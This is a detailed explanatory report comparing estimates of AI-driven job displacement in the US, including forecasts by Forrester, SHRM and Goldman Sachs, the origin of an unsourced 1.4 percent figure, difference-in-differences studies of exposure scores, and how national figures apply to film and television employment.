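To estimate job losses from lost tasks, the researchers used a regression by Autor and Thompson that relates employment in recent decades to changes in the number of tasks in an occupation and the expertise they require. If AI takes over an editor's simplest tasks, for example, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. The relationship is based on past technologies and may not hold for changes as large as those the curve produces. Digital Planet is a university centre, so it has less of a commercial stake than the others, but it wants policymakers to act and publishes the index with recommendations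 for them.

SHRM surveyed 14,245 US workers in April 2026 and estimates that 20 percent of jobs are now at least half automated, up from 15.1 percent a year earlier. It estimates that only 5.1 percent of jobs, or 7.9 million, meet that threshold and have no barrier to displacement. This measured risk fell from 6 percent in 2025 even though automation rose.

The risk fell because workers in highly automated jobs now report more barriers. If barriers were equally common in all jobs, about 8 percent would be at high risk instead of 5.1 percent. SHRM suggests that people who work closely with AI understand better why employers still need them, but these workers also have an interest in believing this. SHRM sells training to personnel managers and advertises its courses alongside its findings. Its figures exclude the self-employed, who include many creative workers.

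Early checks against labour market data have given conflicting results. SHRM found that job postings had fallen since November 2022 by about 25 percent in the lower-risk half of occupations and by around 40 percent in the higher-risk half. OpenAI found that unemployment had risen since early 2024 by 0.6 percentage points in the group it expects to change less and by 0.3 points in each of the other three groups.

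### Where creative occupations land

The estimates agree most about people who work with words. Digital Planet expects 57 percent of writers' and authors' jobs to be lost, the highest share of any occupation, and Goldman Sachs lists proofreaders and copy editors among the occupations at highest risk.

The sources agree less about visual work. Goldman Sachs places photographers among the safest occupations and says that AI has already displaced some graphic designers. But OpenAI's high elasticity for graphic designers suggests that cheaper design would bring in many more customers. Digital Planet expects web and digital interface designers to lose 55 percent of their jobs. SHRM's results imply that between 3.5 and 7.9 percent of jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media are at high risk, which is not unusual compared with other groups.

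Digital Planet's industry figures are easy to misapply to film. It expects a loss of 4.7 percent in Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation and 18.3 percent in Information. Film production is classified under Information, so someone who chose the sector by its name would use a figure about a quarter as large. Even the 18.3 percent isn't an estimate for film, because it averages film with other industries in the sector, including software publishing and telecommunications.

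### Which assumption moves the answer most

Estimates of job losses use data on employment, wages and chatbot use, along with survey responses from workers. They also rely on assumptions, or extrapolations from other technologies, about how quickly AI will be adopted, how much exposed work is worth automating, how much of the savings will reach customers and how demand will respond.

The assumption that most affects a count of displaced workers is how much of the exposed work employers will actually automate. Digital Planet's estimates range from 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs, a factor of seven, depending only on the speed of adoption. Replacing the 23 percent in Arnon's calculation with the two ratios from Li and colleagues changes his result by a factor of nine. SHRM's barriers have a smaller effect, reducing its count by a factor of four.

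Demand matters more for the change in an occupation's total employment because it can turn a loss into a gain, but it is also the input with the weakest evidence. Suppose AI makes freelance graphic designers 20 percent more productive and their labour is the whole cost of a design. They would have about 10 percent more work if the price elasticity of demand were 1.5, and about 10 percent less if it were 0.5.

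## The 1.4 percent figure for the US workforce

The claim that AI will displace about 1.4 percent of the US workforce has no traceable source. People cite it without a study, a definition or a date, so nobody can check it, and it would be wrong to credit it to any particular forecaster. The US had about 170.3 million jobs in 2025, and 1.4 percent of them is about 2.4 million. A 2023 forecast gives the same number of jobs, so it is the most likely source, but this is only a guess.

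### Forrester's 2.4 million jobs

On 30 August 2023 Forrester, a research and advisory firm, forecast that automation and AI would replace 4.9 percent of US jobs by 2030. Generative AI would account for 30 percent of those losses, or about 2.4 million jobs, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI and the Future of Work* (2023). On its podcast, Forrester said generative AI would replace 1.5 percent of jobs and "influence" another 6.9 percent, or 11.08 million.

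Two calculations turn 1.5 percent into 1.4, and the 1.4 percent figure may have come from either or from neither. The first uses a larger total number of jobs. Forrester's percentages imply a total of about 160 million, but dividing the same 2.4 million by the 170.3 million jobs of 2025 gives 1.41 percent. The second uses a different share for generative AI. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* restates generative AI's share of the earlier losses as 29 percent, and 29 percent of 4.9 percent is 1.42 percent.

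The forecast depends on how easy a job is to automate and how strongly generative AI influences it. Technical writers, proofreaders and copywriters rate high on both, so Forrester considered their jobs more likely to disappear. It judged the jobs of editors, authors and lyricists harder to automate and expected AI to change those jobs instead. Digital Planet, however, expects more than half of writers' and authors' jobs to disappear. Forrester's public summaries don't explain how it measured ease of automation, so outsiders can check whether its percentages are consistent with each other but not whether they are reasonable.

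Techopedia's *Generative AI “will replace 2.5 million jobs in the U.S. by 2030”* adds that the losses were to start at 90,000 jobs in 2023. Its headline rounds 2.4 million up to 2.5 million. Forrester's *Tech CEOs Descend On Capitol Hill For Closed-Door Artificial Intelligence Meeting*, a notice about an Associated Press story, gives the date as 2023 instead of 2030, which makes a seven-year forecast look immediate.

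Forrester has since replaced the forecast, so the 1.4 and 1.5 percent figures are out of date. It now expects AI and automation to eliminate 6.1 percent of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. It attributes half of those losses to generative AI, including agents built on it. That is about 5.2 million jobs, or 3 percent of US jobs, twice its earlier estimate for the same year.

*AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, Forrester's press release for the new forecast, is also confusing. It says that AI could account for 6 percent of US job *losses*, but the 10.4 million jobs in the forecast are 6 percent of US *jobs*. Private employers eliminated about 11 percent of their jobs each year before the pandemic, so 6 percent of five years' losses would be only about 3 percent of jobs.

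Forrester also did not intend its national figure to describe a single creative industry. Forrester's *Advertising Agencies In The US Will Automate 7.5% Of Jobs By 2030* forecasts a loss of 32,000 agency jobs, nearly a third of them to generative AI.

### A 1.4 percent that counts hours

One published 1.4 percent figure does describe the whole US workforce, but it measures time saved by using generative AI. In a November 2024 survey, economists asked people who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. These users had saved an average of 5.4 percent of their hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent of total hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). That is about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

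The 1.4 percent figure measures saved hours, not lost jobs, and the economists warn that workers may keep the time as leisure without telling their employers. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites the figure directly before an estimate of workers' losses, so a hurried reader could confuse the two.

The 1.4 percent figure has also changed. The economists revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the survey questions. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows the share of hours saved rising from 1.6 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

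### If the figure does mean jobs

A figure of 1.4 percent may be the share of jobs that AI could do entirely. Arnon's estimate of around 1 percent is the closest match. The 1.8 percent from Eloundou and colleagues is similar, but it counts jobs with more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, so much of the work in those jobs may be unaffected.

The 1.4 percent figure is probably too low as a measure of what AI can do today, because both estimates use judgements from 2023. It could still be too high if task lists leave out the parts of a job that AI can't do. As a forecast of job losses, it could be too high because the law or clients' preferences will protect some jobs that AI could do, or too low because employers may cut teams whose work AI can do only in part.

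The figure could also mean jobs expected to be lost by a certain date, as in Forrester's estimate of 1.5 percent by 2030. The low end of Digital Planet's range, 2.7 million of 151 million jobs, is 1.8 percent, and Goldman Sachs's 2025 estimate for current uses of AI is 2.5 percent. These estimates are based on different dates and adoption rates, so they can't be used to confirm one another.

HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports a figure of similar size. The median economist in a survey expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 61 percent by 2030. That is a drop of 1.6 percentage points among all adults, including retired people. It equals about 2.6 percent of the current labour force, and ageing explains part of it.

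The 1.4 percent forecast would be too low if AI agents spread quickly, which is one reason Forrester raised its own estimate. It would be too high if employers cut jobs that AI can't yet do and then have to hire again. Forrester says that clients who report that their chief executive wants to replace a fifth of the staff with AI have no tested system ready to do the work nine times out of ten. It predicts that companies will quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they attribute to AI.

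The last possibility is that 1.4 percent of jobs have already gone. In August, Fortune (2026) published a YouGov survey that asked employed US adults, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI?" and gave the automation of their tasks as an example. About 3 percent said yes, and roughly 6 percent said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI. The survey's designer, a self-described AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

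The 3 percent figure could be too low because the survey covered only people with jobs, which leaves out anyone who lost one to AI and is still looking. It could be too high because workers don't always know why they lost a job, and because a few careless answers matter a lot when so few people say yes. The figure also counts people who have since found other work, so it doesn't measure how much employment has fallen.

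Layoff counts give a far smaller number. A March 2026 Fortune article reports 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, or about 0.03 percent of US jobs. Some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which inflates the count. But the count leaves out jobs that employers don't refill when someone quits, and commissions that freelancers lose.

Employment statistics can't yet settle the matter. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) found that the data don't exclude even an extreme case, in which every hour that workers say AI saves them has become an equal cut in employment. Workers report that each hour of work with AI saves about 0.36 hours, so in that case employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of work time that involves AI. The data allow a fall of up to 0.39 percent in one of the paper's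 two main comparisons and a larger fall in the other.

A loss of 1.4 percent is therefore possible, but so is no loss. The calculation also assumes that occupations use AI in proportion to their exposure scores and that employment responds equally in all of them. Meng and Chen could not verify either assumption.

### What executives expect

Employers' own forecasts of AI-related job cuts are also small percentages. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed financial executives at US companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries, with help from three central banks.

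| | Baslandze and colleagues | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 734 executives in the US | Nearly 6,000 in the US, UK, Germany and Australia |
| Asked | Around the end of 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Question | How much AI will change total employment at your company | How AI will affect employment at your company |
| Horizon | 2026 | The next three years |
| Average answer | Just under 0.4 percent fewer jobs | 0.7 percent fewer jobs |
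| Number of jobs | About 502,000 | About 1.75 million |

Most of the American responses came from a regular panel of chief financial officers, who answered between 11 November and 16 December 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). The rest came from members of a financial executives' association, companies linked to the Nasdaq exchange, and Duke University alumni. The median company had 118 employees, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*, so Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to match the sizes and sectors of US firms.

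The total of 501,836 jobs looks more exact than it is. Executives chose from a list of ranges, such as a decrease of 1 to 5 percent or "little to no change", and the researchers used the midpoint. A company that expects to lose half a percent of its staff has no range that fits, and one that expects to lose 40 percent counts the same as one that expects to lose 12. Even without these problems, the margin of error would put the total anywhere from about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs.

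The total is also a net figure. Companies with 500 or more employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7 percent on average in 2026, while smaller ones expected a slight increase. The total could therefore understate how many people lose their jobs at large companies, and the small companies that are hiring may want different skills.

The survey asked the executives to describe which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Forty-four percent described some replacement, and half said there would be none. Fortune reported that the 44 percent "plan on some AI-related job cuts", but a finance director who expects software to take over data entry may plan to give the clerk other work. Fortune also called the 502,000 a ninefold increase on the previous year's 55,000 layoffs. The 502,000 is an expected change in employment, which includes jobs that companies don't refill, while the 55,000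 is a count of layoffs that employers blamed on AI.

Yotzov and colleagues report another 1.4 percent figure, which is the average productivity gain executives expect from AI over three years. American executives expect a larger gain of 2.25 percent. This may partly explain why the American survey forecasts a faster loss of jobs, almost 0.4 percent in one year compared with 0.7 percent over three.

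The surveys differ on which industries will make the largest job cuts. In the American survey, finance and high-skill services account for about three-quarters of the expected losses. In the four-country survey, executives in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail expect larger cuts than other executives do. Neither survey is a good basis for estimating losses in a particular industry.

Executives know their own plans better than an outside forecaster does, but they have little experience on which to base a forecast. More than 90 percent of those in the four-country survey said that AI had not affected employment at their company in the past three years. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Neither survey covers freelancers or any hiring by companies that don't exist yet.

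### Questions to ask about a bare percentage

- **Of what?** The total may be jobs, workers, hours or wages. Even among counts of jobs, 1.4 percent of the 125 million that Fortune uses for the American survey is 1.75 million, while 1.4 percent of all 170.3 million is 2.4 million.
- **By when?** A loss of 1.4 percent spread over seven years is 0.2 percent a year. The same loss in one year would be more than three times what the US executives expected for 2026.
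- **Gross or net?** If AI eliminates 3 percent of jobs and creates 2 percent, the net loss is 1 percent, but three times as many people have been displaced.
- **With which AI systems in mind?** A forecast from 2023 may assume a chatbot that needs constant supervision, while one from 2026 may assume agents that can finish a project by themselves.

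## Checking exposure scores against employment records

If exposure scores predict job losses, occupations with high scores should by now be doing worse than those with low ones. Researchers test this by sorting occupations by exposure, often into fifths, and comparing how each group has fared since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They may compare employment, pay, vacancies, unemployment or the rate at which people lose their jobs. The choice of measure can affect the result, because a company that doesn't replace editors who leave reduces employment without making anyone unemployed.

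### Difference-in-differences

Many of these studies use difference-in-differences, a comparison of the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose a city has two occupations (the numbers are invented):

| Occupation | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters (more exposed) | 10,000 | 9,500 | −5% |
| Electricians (less exposed) | 20,000 | 21,000 | +5% |

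The 5 percent fall in the number of copywriters could have many causes. But if their number would have grown by 5 percent without AI, as the number of electricians did, the estimated effect of AI is −5 − 5, or −10 percentage points.

This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether employment in the two groups changed at the same rate before AI arrived. If copywriters had already been falling behind electricians by 2 points a year, and the comparison covers three years, the old trend accounts for 6 of the 10 points and leaves 4 to attribute to AI.

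The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the less exposed group. If data centres hire electricians, or would-be copywriters retrain as electricians, the estimate exaggerates the harm to copywriters. The result is only relative, so it would still be −10 if the number of copywriters had stayed the same while the number of electricians grew by 10 percent.

With data on many occupations, researchers use a regression. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), estimate an equation of this form for every occupation and month:

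outcome = *a* + *m* + *b* × exposure × after + error

Here *a* is the occupation's usual level, *m* is the change shared by all occupations that month, and "after" is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 from December. The aim is to estimate *b*, the extra change in an occupation with an exposure of 1 compared with one at 0. Because exposure varies by degree, this requires a stricter assumption than the simple example did, namely that occupations at every level of exposure would have followed the same path without AI.

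### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that exposure scores predict anything comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025 version) uses data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

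The 16 percent figure accounts for changes at each firm, so if a firm has a bad year and cuts all kinds of staff equally, those cuts don't count as an effect of AI. The three Stanford researchers got similar results when they left out technology firms and occupations that people can do remotely.

The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the shortfall at 19 percent. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the roughly 110 there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations.

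Without adjusting for firms, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The earlier figure of 16 percent did adjust for firms, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 percent. Estimates that adjust for firms still point in the same direction, but they proved sensitive to improvements in how the researchers processed the data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in their sample grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay also differs little by exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and commissions.

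The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed ones, where layoffs would have raised the rate of leaving. Most of the gap therefore reflects lost opportunities, as when no agency will hire a graduate as a junior copywriter. It is not displacement in the strict sense, which means people losing jobs they already held.

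The update also supports separating automation from augmentation. The researchers scored occupations on both, using records of how people use Claude. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 points less in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) higher. Their employment growth had no clear link to the augmentation score, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where that score was higher.

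### What else could explain the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in more than their exposure. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth, and how the estimate changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences:

| Adjusted for | Relative change, in points | Margin of error |
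|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them barely changes the estimate. Adjusting for education halves it. That reduction is hard to interpret because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare. The lower estimate is better if graduates faced problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge they bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

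The parallel-trends assumption is also doubtful. Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, leaving the exposed occupations roughly back at their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The remaining 17 points are therefore harder to explain as a return to normal.

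The fall is steepest in the states where people use Claude most, which is some evidence that AI is a cause, though those states may differ in other ways. Summarizing the update in *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, with few firms of fewer than ten staff and no freelancers. From 2022 to 2024, the relative fall was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. The two estimates are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration,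 and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

Government records of employers and their staff show a similar pattern. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) sorted combinations of industry and state by exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it remained stable in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was again the main cause. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

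### Studies that find no effect

In a 2025 study for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points for the least exposed. A forecast of job losses would imply the opposite. The most exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations.

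Those results use the scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Results with the other measures were broadly similar, but with two of them, the GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and the scores by Eisfeldt and colleagues, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more for the most exposed workers than for everyone else. Eckhardt and Goldschlag call these differences quite small. They also warn that exposed workers tend to be better educated and better paid, which could explain their lower unemployment.

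Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job advertisements or job losses. They compared occupations by predicted adoption, the share of workers expected to use generative AI given the occupation's exposure. After ChatGPT's release, an occupation with predicted adoption ten percentage points higher had an estimated 2.7 percent fewer job advertisements than it would otherwise have had. The share of its workers who moved into unemployment each month was an estimated 0.14 percentage points higher. Both estimates are in the direction of harm, but either could be due to chance.

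The researchers say their results rule out anything close to the large-scale displacement that people fear. That is fair for the most extreme forecasts, but the margins of error are wide. For the same ten-point difference in adoption, the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 8 percent in job advertisements and a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points in the monthly job-loss rate. That rate is normally about 1.1 percent, so job losses could have risen by a third without the study detecting it. Over a year, about four more people in every hundred would become unemployed.

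Other studies compare firms or workers that use AI with those that don't. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a March 2026 note by economists at the Federal Reserve, found no fall in job postings at firms or in industries with more AI adoption. It covered only total postings, so increases in some occupations could hide cuts in others. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to government records. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, they found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours.

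### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies treat age. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11 percent fall in their number reduces total employment by only about 1 percent. Growth among older workers can easily offset that. A study that averages all ages could therefore find no decline even if the Stanford estimate were right.

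Unemployment is also a poor measure of reduced hiring. Household surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't belong to any exposure group. A graduate who wanted to be a copywriter but waits tables instead isn't counted as unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the fall in exposed ones, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds dropped by only 1.9 percent.

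*Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study based on a government household survey, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. Their employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, as graduates often do. Layoffs contributed little. The finding is close to the Stanford result, even though the Stanford study used data from employers.

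The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) combined Anthropic's exposure scores with job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. Vacancies in exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing people in these occupations, the gap should have kept growing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also found that the decline had started too early for ChatGPT to have caused all of it.

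The early start may explain an odd result in the NBER conference paper. When Hartley and colleagues replaced their usual exposure scores with Anthropic's, they found that job advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11 percent for every ten points of predicted adoption. They distrust this result because Anthropic's scores reflect actual use, and firms already under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI sooner. They also used Lightcast data, but only from February 2021. If vacancies in these occupations were already falling before ChatGPT, comparing averages before and after its release would count part of that fall as an effect of AI.

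The New York Fed also found no clear difference between junior and senior vacancies within exposed occupations, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in hiring only among the young. But junior jobs don't always go to young workers, and some advertised jobs are never filled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

### Results from autumn 2026

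New results from France resemble the Stanford ones. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

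*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers the United States in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu argue that this graduating class may be the first to enter the job market with AI used widely enough at work for its effects to be detectable. June, July and August matter most because graduates' unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

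Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu repeated the test with a broader measure that includes graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, and still found no significant increase. These results make a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely. They don't rule out a shift into worse jobs, because a graduate who waits tables still counts as employed.

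### Frey and Osborne's scores after a decade

Older scores have had more time to prove themselves. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Chicago Fed, checked Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores against changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024:

| Risk of automation | Occupations | Average change in employment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −51% (telemarketers) to +131% (models) |
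| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −45% (production workers' helpers) to +29% (personal financial advisers) |
| Low | 16 | +8% | −16% (mathematicians) to +55% (prosthodontists) |

The scores separated low-risk occupations from the rest, but they were a poor guide to any particular occupation. Proofreaders and technical writers were both rated high-risk, yet employment fell by 33 percent for proofreaders and grew by 9 percent for technical writers. Average wages rose by more than 20 percent in all three groups.

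The averages also depend heavily on a few occupations, because each occupation counts equally whatever its size. Without one occupation, models, the high-risk group's average would be about −6 percent, the same as the moderate group's. The 70 occupations are also not a representative sample, because they come from Microsoft's lists of the occupations with the highest and lowest AI applicability, which leave out everything in between.

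Microsoft's own scores were worse at predicting decline. Employment grew by about 4 percent in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1 percent in those with the lowest. But generative AI was not yet widely used for most of the period, and the pandemic hit physical work hardest, so this is a weak test of the scores. Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure is better understood as a sign that an occupation will change than as a forecast of its decline.

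### How many jobs have gone so far

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The bank's economists combined two scores, one for how easily AI could replace workers and one for how much it could help them. They found that helping workers had added about 9,000 jobs a month, which implies that replacing them had removed about 25,000.

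Over a year, the net effect is about 192,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent of all US jobs. Goldman Sachs thinks the true effect is probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully include hiring for data centre construction or the extra demand that productivity gains create. The estimate relies on exposure scores to identify the affected jobs, so it isn't an independent test of those scores.

Counts of announced layoffs don't depend on exposure scores. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports Goldman Sachs's December tally of 208,000 job cuts attributed to AI since May 2023, only about 1,200 of them in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the bank compared those cuts with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres.

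Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers announce. In a YouGov survey published by Fortune, 3 percent of respondents said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If that share held for all employed Americans, about 5 million people would have lost jobs this way, more than twenty times the number of announced cuts. Small employers rarely announce layoffs, which may explain some of the gap. But the 3 percent represents only about 38 of the 1,250 people surveyed, and about as many were unsure.

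Workers' expectations are gloomier still. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, US workers on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. People who used AI for more hours a week were more worried, even compared with others in similar occupations. They may have learned something about AI's abilities that employment statistics don't yet show, or they may be wrong about how their employers will use it.

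### What the scores have predicted

Exposure scores have been most successful at predicting where young people would find fewer openings, and much less successful at predicting which experienced workers would lose their jobs. This seriously limits their use for estimating displacement, because most people in an exposed occupation are not aged 22 to 25.

Even for young workers, the fall in employment is not proportional to the exposure score. In the Stanford data, without adjustments, employment in the middle fifth of occupations changed about as much as in the least exposed fifth. Relative to the least exposed fifth, it fell by 14.5 points in the second most exposed fifth and by 17.9 points in the most exposed. The scores therefore roughly separated the occupations with large relative falls from the rest.

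Null results from these years are weak evidence about the effects of later AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data end in early 2025, as do the job advertisements in the NBER conference paper. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent between October 2025 and November 2026. Neither study could have measured the effects of that improvement, and employers usually need time to reorganise work around a new tool.

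Employers may also be waiting for a downturn before they replace workers with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. The bank expects firms to keep hiring and firing little for another year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If Briggs is right, a few calm years are weak evidence that AI can't replace people. But a forecast of delayed layoffs is hard to disprove until a recession comes.

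The tests may become less reliable as AI improves. Many sort occupations by ratings from 2023, which were based on a system that could not process video. If newer AI reduces work for animators and film editors as well as for copywriters, some jobs in the less exposed comparison group will disappear too. The difference in job losses between the groups could then shrink while total losses grow. Studies limited to artists or media industries can detect this better than comparisons across the whole economy.

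## Why national figures do not fit film and television

The 21.4 percent figure from CVL Economics' survey of entertainment executives equals about 118,500 jobs in US film, television and animation, which implies a workforce of about 554,000. Applying the unsourced national figure of 1.4 percent to the same workforce gives about 7,800 jobs, about a fifteenth as many.

The figure of 7,800 is not evidence of how many film jobs AI will displace. Film, television and animation make up only 0.3 percent of the 170.3 million US jobs, so even if AI eliminated all of them, the national loss would grow by just a third of a percentage point. A national loss of 1.4 percent is therefore compatible with almost any loss in film.

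The result also depends on who counts as working in film. According to the Motion Picture Association's *The American Motion Picture and Television Industry* (2025), the industry has 856,000 direct jobs. The association, which represents the major studios, also puts the jobs that the industry supports at 2.32 million, including some at caterers, dry cleaners and theme parks. The payroll counts of the Bureau of Labor Statistics are much smaller:

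| Workforce | Jobs | 1.4 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs, Motion Picture Association | 856,000 | 12,000 |
| Film, television and animation, implied by CVL Economics | 554,000 | 7,800 |
| Motion picture and video payrolls, with cinemas, May 2023 | 403,840 | 5,700 |
| Film and video production payrolls, February 2026 | 185,200 | 2,600 |

A loss of 2,600 jobs would be too small to detect in the monthly records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 13,500 more production jobs in January 2026 than in December, and 15,000 fewer in February than in January.

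### Using the industry's own mix of jobs

A better estimate starts from the staffing pattern, the mix of occupations that an industry employs. The estimator gives each occupation an exposure score, multiplies it by the occupation's share of the industry's jobs, and adds up the results:

industry exposure = job share of occupation 1 × its score + job share of occupation 2 × its score + …

The table applies two indices to the eleven largest occupations in the motion picture and video industries in May 2023, plus writers. Arnon's index is the percentage of tasks exposed to AI, and Microsoft's is an applicability score based on Copilot conversations. Each occupation has the average score of its group, and Arnon's groups are broader than Microsoft's.

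| Occupation | Jobs | Arnon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ushers and ticket takers | 58,370 | 17.5% | 0.27 |
| Producers and directors | 51,050 | 45.8% | 0.16 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 18,310 | 18.1% | 0.20 |
| Actors | 15,530 | 45.8% | 0.16 |
| Film and video editors | 14,790 | 45.8% | 0.18 |
| General and operations managers | 13,870 | 49.9% | 0.11 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 12,280 | 45.8% | 0.20 |
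| Camera operators | 9,540 | 45.8% | 0.18 |
| Audio and video technicians | 9,510 | 45.8% | 0.18 |
| Editors of text | 8,410 | 45.8% | 0.38 |
| Production and planning clerks | 7,480 | 75.5% | 0.19 |
| Writers and authors | 2,820 | 45.8% | 0.38 |

These twelve occupations account for 55 percent of the industry's jobs. Their weighted average is 37.3 percent on Arnon's index and 0.21 on Microsoft's, compared with 40.7 percent and 0.21 for the whole industry.

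Microsoft's scores aren't percentages of work, so only its rankings can be compared with Arnon's, and the two differ sharply. General managers rank second on Arnon's index and last on Microsoft's. Ushers rank last on Arnon's index, but only people who work with text rank above them on Microsoft's. Ushers, like porters and concierges, spend much of their day answering questions.

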